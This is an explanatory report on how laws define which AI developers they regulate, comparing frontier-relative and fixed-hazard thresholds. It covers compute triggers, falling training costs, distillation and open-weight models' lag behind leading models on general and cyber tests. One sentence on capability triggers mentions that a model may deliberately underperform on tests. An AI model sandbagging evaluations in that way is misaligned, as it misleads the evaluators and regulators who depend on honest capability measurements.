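# Frontier-relative and fixed-hazard thresholds in the regulation of AI developers

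## What does it mean for a law to target the frontier or a fixed level of danger?

Developer-focused regulation of artificial intelligence puts legal duties on the companies that build AI models, regardless of what their customers later do with them. A developer may have to publish a safety plan, test its models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report serious incidents to a government. By August 2026, three US states and the European Union had statutes governing the most capable general-purpose models, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. These laws address very large harms, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Rules against discrimination or surveillance mostly apply to how people use a system.

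The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule without some way to tell whether a given product is in the regulated category. Before defining that category, a legislature has to decide which developers it wants to cover. It might want to cover those who lead the field at any given moment, because their newest models can do things that no earlier model could. Or it might want to cover every developer whose model could help someone make, say, a biological weapon, however far behind the leaders that developer is. At first, both groups may consist of the same few companies. They will differ once other developers build models as capable as the ones that first caused alarm.

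### How developers build, copy and release models

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. Developers set these numbers by training. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the model's errors on enormous amounts of text, images or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce.

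Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations, the figure several laws use. The paper puts the cost of renting chips for a run of that size at about $70 million, on what it calls a rather optimistic assumption, and the cost for a 10^25 run at about $7 million. At around the same time, the Institute for Law & AI put the cost of a 10^26 run above $100 million.

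The 10^26 figure is a total number of operations, but it is easy to mistake for a rate. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gave it as operations per second.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on extra data, to adapt it to a task or make it more useful in general. It usually takes only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates that the improvements developers make after pre-training can together raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a good deal in ability. These differences have become more important because, as Bengio and colleagues report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

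In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate them. The student gains much of the teacher's ability at a small fraction of the cost. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because the method needs a teacher that already has the ability, it cannot directly advance the best models, but it can bring other developers closer to them, even when the leader keeps its weights secret.

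An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples and contrasts them with closed models such as Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, which outsiders can use only through services the developer controls. The report associates open models with benefits for competition, privacy and science, but also with greater exposure to misuse.

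### The two targets in words and symbols

Suppose that a single score, c, measures how capable each model is. Let F(t) stand for the frontier at date t, meaning the highest score that any model has reached by then. Let m be a margin that the legislature chooses, and let H be the score at which a model becomes dangerous enough to worry about. The two targets are then:

- frontier-relative target at date t: every model with c ≥ F(t) − m
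- fixed-hazard target: every model with c ≥ H

The two kinds of law differ because the best model's score, F(t), can rise while the hazard threshold, H, stays fixed. For example, let H be 80 and let the frontier-relative threshold be F(t) − m, with m = 10. When the best model scores 70, the frontier-relative law covers models that score 60 or more, none of them dangerous by this measure, and the fixed-hazard law covers no models. When the best model scores 90, both thresholds are 80, so the two laws cover the same models. When the best model scores 100, the frontier-relative threshold rises to 90, and that law no longer covers models between 80 and 90, though they are as capable as before. The fixed-hazard law still covers them, along with any new model that reaches 80.

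Both ideas appear in policy documents and legislation. Governments' official definition of "frontier AI" at first referred to "today's most advanced models" and later to "the most advanced models". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take the dropped word to imply that the frontier changes as models improve. The EU's AI Act uses similar language to define high-impact capabilities. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed, used a fixed level instead. Besides models above a compute threshold, it covered any model whose training compute could reasonably be expected to give it performance similar to or greater than that of a model trained on more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Because the date fixed the level of performance, a developer that reached it in 2030 with a tenth of the compute would still have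 fallen under the bill, however advanced the leading models were by then.

The research group Epoch AI uses both kinds of category in its dataset *Data on AI Models*. A "frontier" model is one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released, and a "large-scale" model is any trained with more than 10^23 operations. A model keeps the frontier label permanently because the label depends on its rank at release. A frontier-relative law must specify whether its category is also permanent or whether a developer's duties lapse when its model falls behind. The definition above follows the stricter reading, in which every model's status is reassessed at each date.

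This notation simplifies in two ways. A model can be excellent at finding software flaws and mediocre at chemistry, so a working law would need several values of H, one for each kind of harm. H also marks a level of capability rather than a level of risk. Koessler and her co-authors define risk as the likelihood and severity of harm together, and that depends on much besides the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks and governments can withstand an attack. If defences improve, a model that scores 80 may do less damage in 2030 than it would have done in 2026. A legislature with a fixed-hazard target might then have good reason to raise H, but it would not raise H merely because somebody else had built a better model.

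### Target, trigger and update rule

Nobody can measure c directly, and developers want to know before they start training whether a law will apply to them. Legislators therefore write the law around something easier to measure. A law's target is the group of models or developers that the legislature wants to reach. Its trigger is the measurable test that decides who is covered. Its update rule is the procedure for changing the trigger after the law has passed.

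Training compute has been the preferred trigger, for practical reasons that Heim and Koessler set out. A developer can calculate it in advance from its plans, and a company that rents out chips can check it without seeing the model. A developer also cannot easily reduce it, using the methods available at the time, without making the model worse. The weakness is that compute correlates only loosely with a model's accuracy in training, as does accuracy with capability, and capability with risk. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that capability tests should then determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

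Some triggers test capability directly. Executive Order 14409, which the US government issued in June 2026, calls for classified benchmarking of models' cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Such a trigger is closer to what a fixed-hazard law is meant to target, but it takes more resources to apply and gives a firm answer only once the model exists. Evaluators also struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a developer or the model itself may deliberately underperform on tests.

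Legislators can also combine triggers, and a law's coverage then depends on whether a model must meet all of them or only one. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models that met either a compute test or a capability test, so it included efficient models below the compute threshold. The final version dropped the capability test and added to the 10^26-operation threshold a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which could only narrow the law's coverage.

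A fixed compute threshold is a trigger, and the number alone doesn't show whether the law targets the frontier or a fixed level of danger. Over time, it cannot keep tracking either. To follow the frontier, the threshold would have to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. After three years at that pace, a threshold that once matched the largest run would be one sixty-fourth of the new largest run. To follow a fixed level of capability, the threshold would have to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the threshold stays the same, a frontier-relative law begins to cover developers well behind the leaders, while a fixed-hazard law begins to miss capable models with small training runs.

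How a law updates its threshold matters because frontier-relative and fixed-hazard targets call for changes in opposite directions. Heim and Koessler describe two designs. A law can state a number and have a regulator revise it, or it can state a formula that updates automatically, such as one tenth of the compute used to train the largest model to date. The formula suits a frontier-relative target. A regulator can serve either target, but has to know which one the law is meant to track.

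### Where the 10^26 figure came from

The number entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. The order sets out a target, a trigger and an update rule in separate clauses (Federal Register, 2023).

The order targeted "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that show, or could easily be modified to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. Apart from the size condition, this is a fixed-hazard target, because it does not depend on how a model compares with the best one of the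 day.

Until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions, the order's reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. The order required the Secretary to revise the conditions "as needed on a regular basis" but did not specify whether the threshold should go up or down.

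When the order came out, the most capable models on the market had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, the Institute for Law & AI notes, so the 10^26 threshold lay above all of them. ABC News likewise reported that the drafters of such rules saw the threshold as an imperfect way to tell existing systems from the next generation. On that account, the figure was set relative to the frontier of 2023, a little beyond it. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, instead defended the same figure on grounds of danger, saying that it exempted models that, on the evidence then available, lacked the ability to cause critical harm. The two justifications agreed in 2023 and 2024 because the people who wrote these rules believed that the best existing models were still below the danger level, and that the next models to advance the frontier would also be the first that might be dangerous.

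Critics attacked the compute threshold from the beginning. Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for compute as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, conceded that the thresholds did not capture exactly what their drafters wanted, but thought compute was roughly the best measure available. Much of this dispute was about what should trigger the law. Because no model had yet crossed the threshold, hardly anyone had reason to ask what the law was meant to target.

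Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to exceed the executive order's threshold. President Donald Trump had already revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The order's provisional number remains in state law, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

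### Five invented firms

The example below illustrates the differences using five hypothetical firms, each with one model, and a hypothetical scoring scale. The leader scores 100, the danger level H is 80, and the margin is 10 points, so the frontier band starts at 90.

| Firm | Capability | Training compute | Annual revenue | Frontier-relative target | Fixed-hazard target | Bare 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
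| A | 100 | 10^27 | $20 billion | covered | covered | covered |
| B | 95 | 3 × 10^26 | $100 million | covered | covered | covered |
| C | 84 | 3 × 10^24 | $50 million | – | covered | – |
| D | 75 | 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion | – | – | covered |
| E | 88 | 2 × 10^25 | $200 million | – | covered | – |

Firm A is the leader. Firm B is a young company with a lot of computing power and few customers so far. Firm C distilled its model from A's for $6 million. Firm D is a large, rich company that spent heavily on training but got a mediocre model. Firm E is a foreign developer that releases its weights openly and sells in the EU and the United States. The three tests in the table don't depend on revenue, but some laws add a revenue condition that decides some cases.

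The frontier-relative target covers A and B, and the fixed-hazard target covers A, B, C and E. The bare compute line covers A, B and D. Its only mistake under the frontier-relative target is including D. It makes three mistakes under the fixed-hazard target, because it includes D, whose model is below the danger level, and leaves out C and E, whose models are above it.

A regulator could correct the error about the frontier by moving the compute threshold to 2.5 × 10^26, which would exclude D and keep A and B, but no compute threshold would work for the fixed-hazard target. From most compute to least, the firms are A, B, D, E and C. A threshold low enough to cover E, such as 10^25, also covers D and still misses C, and one low enough to cover C covers all five. D's model used more compute than E's or C's but is less capable, so a law meant to cover E and C but not D must use a criterion other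 than compute.

The table also holds for only one date. Suppose A releases a new model that scores 106. The frontier band would then start at 96, and B, at 95, would fall outside it. If B's duties depended on being near the frontier, they would end that day, although its model would be no less capable. Under a fixed-hazard law, A's release would change nothing for B, C or E.

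## Why does a given capability spread while the lead stays with a few firms?

In 2017, training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this case to illustrate how the cost of training a model to any fixed level of performance falls over time. They argue that this trend brings old capabilities within reach of smaller developers and also helps the largest developers reach new ones first.

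### The access effect and the performance effect

Training gets cheaper because chip makers sell more computation per dollar and researchers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. In the notation of Pilz and colleagues, an investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, which produce a model with performance f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions give higher values for the same input every year.

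The improvement lowers the price of reaching a fixed level of performance, so more developers can afford to reach it. The paper calls this the access effect. The same improvement also lets a developer build a better model on a fixed budget, which is the performance effect. It benefits every developer, including the richest. By the time a small company can afford to match last year's best model, the company that built that model has used the same cheaper chips and better methods to build a better one. The access effect adds models above the hazard level H, while the performance effect raises the frontier F(t).

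Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, which can be measured directly (for example, by how well it predicts text it has not seen), from its capabilities, which are the problems it can solve in the real world. Performance rises smoothly with investment, but a capability may appear abruptly. They therefore expect dangerous capabilities to emerge first in the models of the largest investors and reach others later, but they cannot predict the level of performance at which a particular capability will appear.

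The model assumes that what a developer can achieve depends mainly on compute. This is an acknowledged simplification, since large training runs also need talented engineers, and money alone does not guarantee a powerful AI model. Firm D, for example, spent heavily on a mediocre one.

### How long before a smaller budget is enough

Suppose that reaching level H costs K dollars today. Let a be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year, and p the factor by which a dollar buys more computation each year. After t years, the same level costs K/(a·p)^t. A developer with a training budget of B dollars can afford it once that cost has fallen to B, which happens after

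t = ln(K/B) / ln(a·p) years.

With the conventional values a = 3 and p = 1.4, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year. If K is $100 million, roughly the price of a 10^26 run in the estimates from 2024, a budget of $10 million is enough after about 1.6 years, and $1 million after about 3.2. Each further tenfold cut in the budget adds about 1.6 years.

The cost of reaching a given capability fell at similar rates in past cases. The ImageNet figures imply a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues also cite GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the cost, which would be a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

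Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a newer figure for p, with chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Replacing 1.4 with 1.49 shortens the two waiting times only slightly, to 1.5 and 3.1 years.

The value of a matters much more, and researchers disagree widely about it. The figure of 3 has credible support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a study of prices, which imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. These estimates agree less than they appear to, because the price study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running models, while the Epoch AI figure concerns training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study.

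In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He reached it after reviewing published estimates that ranged from 1.1- to 300-fold. Most of those estimates take a list of existing models and find the least compute that achieved a given score at each date. Developers often keep their compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy, so each trend line may rest on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls this method "quite unreliable". It used the method among others and found reductions of 2- to 400-fold a year, with a median near 10.

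Experiments avoid some of these problems but have so far been small. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over that period, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, which suggests that they multiply. If so, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But these runs were ten million times smaller than a 10^26 run, and they covered only pre-training.

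At the other extreme is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks the models that reached each capability level with less compute than any before them, and averages the resulting trends using weights chosen by the author's judgment. This measures roughly what drafters of a fixed-hazard law need to know, since a follower may save compute by copying as well as by inventing. The subjective weights are a good reason not to rely on the exact number.

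The table applies the formula to four values of a, with p = 1.49 and K = $100 million. The last column gives the training compute that would be needed two years from now to reach the capability that 10^26 operations produce today.

| Value of a | Source | $10 million is enough after | $1 million is enough after | Compute equivalent to 10^26 after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Patel and Han | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 2.8 × 10^25 |
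| 3 | conventional estimate | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 60 | MIRI | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |

A value of 3 now looks cautious, because most of the evidence behind it excludes post-training, where developers have made many of their recent gains. Even with that value, a capability that once required a $100 million training run can be produced for $1 million little more than three years later.

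### What happens to a line at 10^26

A compute threshold counts operations, so where it should be set depends on a, the factor by which the operations needed for a given capability fall each year, and not on the price of chips. If 10^26 operations produce capability H on the day a law passes, then after t years the same capability takes 10^26/a^t. With a = 3, a threshold meant to hold capability fixed must fall to about 10^25 after two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same calculation in chips: a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. The paper concludes that to detect training to a given level of capability, governments must monitor either a growing amount of computing hardware or a large amount from the start.

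By contrast, a threshold meant to cover only the leading firms has to rise. If their largest training runs grow by a factor of g each year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 operations must reach 10^26 × g^t after t years. Epoch AI has estimated g at 4 to 5 for language models. At 4.5, the threshold reaches about 2 × 10^27 after two years, and at the fivefold rate in *Trends in AI* it reaches 2.5 × 10^27. Both figures extrapolate a trend for which Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025.

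The ratio between the two correct lines therefore grows by a factor of a·g each year. With g = 4.5, the upper line is about 180 times the lower one after two years if a = 3, and about 2,000 times if a = 10. A threshold that stays at 10^26 operations ends up between them, so it covers runs as small as one twentieth of a leader's but excludes any model that reached the original danger level with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

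A training-compute threshold that rises on schedule can still miss the leading developers if larger training runs stop being their main source of improvement. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A threshold set just below GPT-4.5's training compute could have missed GPT-5, the company's next flagship.

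### Faster ways to reach a level that someone else has reached

The formula describes a developer that trains a model from scratch, which many followers don't have to do. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The same proportional saving would cut the cost of a $100 million model to $3 million at once, equivalent to more than two years of ordinary progress at a = 3. This is only a rough guide, because DistilBERT was a small model imitating another small one, and some estimates of a may already include savings from distillation, which would then be counted twice.

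Followers can also narrow the gap through post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training. But their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful answers or actions. A company with a base model as good as GPT-4o's could in principle make the same gain without another large pre-training run, though it is less clear whether it could do so cheaply. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, so the richest developers may have an advantage here too.

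A user can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds. This adds nothing to training compute, so a model well under a legal threshold may reach H if its user pays for enough computation on each question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that developers can spread the cost of training over every later use, whereas the cost of running a model recurs each time. That is a serious burden for a company with millions of customers, but a much smaller one for someone who needs answers to a few hundred questions.

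The cost of running models has fallen even faster than conventional estimates suggest the cost of training has. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at a cost of about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model scored as well for $0.0004 a question.

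The price of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after that score first becomes possible, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may at first charge a premium, which competition then removes. If so, part of the decline comes from shrinking profit margins rather than technical progress.

The 13-fold figure measures what a customer pays to use a model that somebody has already trained, so it should not replace a·p in the formula above. It becomes the relevant number when a developer releases its weights, because anyone can then obtain the capability for the price of the hardware to run it, and K no longer matters to them. Pilz and colleagues describe such a release as irreversible, since the developer gives up all control over later use. The hardware need not be expensive. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient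 updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

For a fixed-hazard law, counting the developers who can afford a training run underestimates how many people can obtain a dangerous capability, because one company's decision to publish can spread that capability in a day as widely as falling training costs would over years.

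### What keeps the lead with a few firms

None of these methods gives a follower the money to build the next frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year. This higher spending and better chips together account for the roughly fivefold annual growth in the models' training compute.

In the cost model, a follower that always spends one tenth as much as the leader reaches each capability level ln(10)/ln(3.5·a·p) years later, or about ten months with a = 3 and p = 1.49. This delay stays constant as long as the two budgets grow at the same rate. If the follower's budget stays flat instead, its models still improve, but it falls behind by a further five and a half months every year. In both cases, the follower eventually passes any fixed H but never takes the lead.

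Few companies can increase their spending on compute as fast as Anthropic has. It spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A $100 million training run would have been about 1% of that quarter's spending.

Chips are also concentrated, though less than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used between 10% and 15%. That leaves others plenty of hardware to train and run models of last year's quality. But OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's total tripled, and the leaders have begun to rent computing power from rivals. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year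 for all of one data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another.

Large budgets may also make new methods more valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. To match the transformer's results, the older network needed about 6 times as much compute when the transformer used 10^15 operations, and about 26 times as much when it used 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, a developer with a small budget gains less from the same published discovery, and a single value of *a* exaggerates how fast it catches up. However, the evidence comes from very small runs, and the paper extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real models. Patel and Han give another reason to expect this advantage: much research on model design has gone into preventing very large runs from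 breaking down, which helps only developers who can afford such runs.

The explanation so far has assumed that everyone learns of new methods at the same time, but leading companies keep many to themselves. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

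Companies also keep whole models back. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pre-training results that included an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2, its best public model (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A competitor cannot distil a model it cannot query, so the delay between training and release protects the lead. This delay also means the frontier may be ahead of any model the public or a regulator can test.

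A record of 13 models since GPT-3.5, which was released in 2022, suggests that at least one leading firm has recently sped up. It tracks log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

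On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pre-training, and once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the sharp bend in the curve shows OpenAI catching up with its backlog, and the pace should slow again. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. The record also omits reinforcement learning, a limitation that Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

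The data cover only one company, so they cannot show whether followers have sped up too. If OpenAI's gain came from better methods that it can keep secret, its lead will lengthen until others rediscover them. If the gain came from methods that spread quickly, *a* has risen for everybody, and the compute threshold that holds capability fixed must fall faster than the table's middle rows imply.

The leaders' computing power cannot keep growing at its present rate indefinitely. Epoch AI gives a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than the total. They would hold about 80% within five years, and after that could grow little faster than the industry. If the growth of their largest runs slowed to the world's recent rate of threefold a year, the line that tracks the frontier would rise ninefold in two years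 instead of about twentyfold, as it does now. The line that tracks a fixed danger would keep falling, because it depends on a and not on how much the leaders spend.

The lead in capability would disappear only if models approached a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Extra investment in them gains almost nothing, so small developers do as well as large ones. General-purpose models show no sign of such a ceiling yet. Epoch AI's index of the best model's capabilities rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

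## How far behind the leaders were other developers by late 2026?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model scored about as well on general tests as the best closed model had three months before. In October, the gap on tests of hacking ability was six to seven months. A follower's lag is the time between a leading model reaching a capability level and the follower's model reaching it. In the earlier notation, a follower whose model scores c on date t has a lag of t minus the first date on which F was at least c.

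*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days between the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored as high on a common index and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier open-weight flagships show no steady trend. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

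These are lags at release. Each lag then grows by one day each day until the follower releases a better model, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

### General capability

Epoch AI put the average lag of the leading open-weight models at three months in October 2025. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Chinese developers make most of the strongest open models. A separate Epoch AI comparison, whose newest models date from December 2025, found that Chinese developers had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States. The Chinese average is longer than the open-weight averages partly because it goes back further.

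A difference of a few months between two such figures may mean very little. The frontier rises in steps, one release at a time, so a tiny difference in a follower's score can change which frontier model it is matched to. In Epoch AI's data, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 7 April 2026 and scored 149.9. The first closed model to score that high was GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Kimi K2.6 came out two weeks after GLM-5.1 and scored 151.6, just above GPT-5, so it is matched to Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. The two followers' lags differ by three months, even though their scores are less than two points apart and the uncertainty on each score spans about ten.

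The choice of tests can matter even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the probability that the model solves the task is

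p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)).

Fitting this formula to all the results puts every model on one scale, even if some models have no results for some of the tests. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look comparable to models only two months old.

CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Two were not public, and V4 Pro did much worse on those. On PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or its training data may include the answers. The easiest tests also no longer distinguish between strong models. The eight-month figure therefore better indicates how V4 Pro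 would do on unfamiliar work.

Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.2, fits the same pattern. The company placed it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out.

All these lags are based on released models, and the true lags are probably longer because leading companies keep some models back. Followers do too, which offsets some of the difference, but the leaders have more reason to wait. For example, Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, so a measure based on public releases leaves it out.

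### How many firms lead, and how many have passed last year's level

The lag of the best follower doesn't show how many developers are close behind that follower. The table gives a rough count, based on Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, of the developers with a released model at or above each of three levels that OpenAI models had reached during 2025.

| Level on the index | OpenAI model that reached it | Developers at or above it by May 2026 |
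|---|---|---|
| 147.3 | o3, April 2025 | at least 8: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai |
| 150.0 | GPT-5, August 2025 | at least 6: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba |
| 153.7 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | at least 4: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta |

At least eight developers, three of them Chinese, had passed a level about a year old. All four that had passed the December 2025 level were American. Some of these margins are far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. xAI's Grok 4 beat o3 by less than 0.2 points, and Z.ai missed the GPT-5 level by less than 0.1 points.

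The number of firms "at the frontier" also depends on the margin m, which a legislature would have to choose. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April. A margin of five points below that score would also include models from Google, Anthropic and Meta. A margin of three points would exclude Meta's Muse Spark by more than a point and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by less than 0.2 points.

By December 2026, at least seven developers had passed the GPT-5.2 level. CAISI's assessment adds Z.ai to the four American firms. Raschka's comparison adds Moonshot and Amazon, whose newest open models match closed ones from the summer of 2026. Z.ai, Moonshot and Amazon all publish their weights. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the open-weight frontier.

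Even so, the lead remained concentrated. In Raschka's comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on 3 December, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo.

### Hacking ability

A general index is a poor substitute for the hazard level H, which concerns one kind of harm at a time. Researchers have published the most direct comparisons for cyberattacks.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest would typically need an expert with ten years' security experience. Each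 model had five attempts at each task.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models released four months before it. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The range called "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leader in hacking even when it was new.

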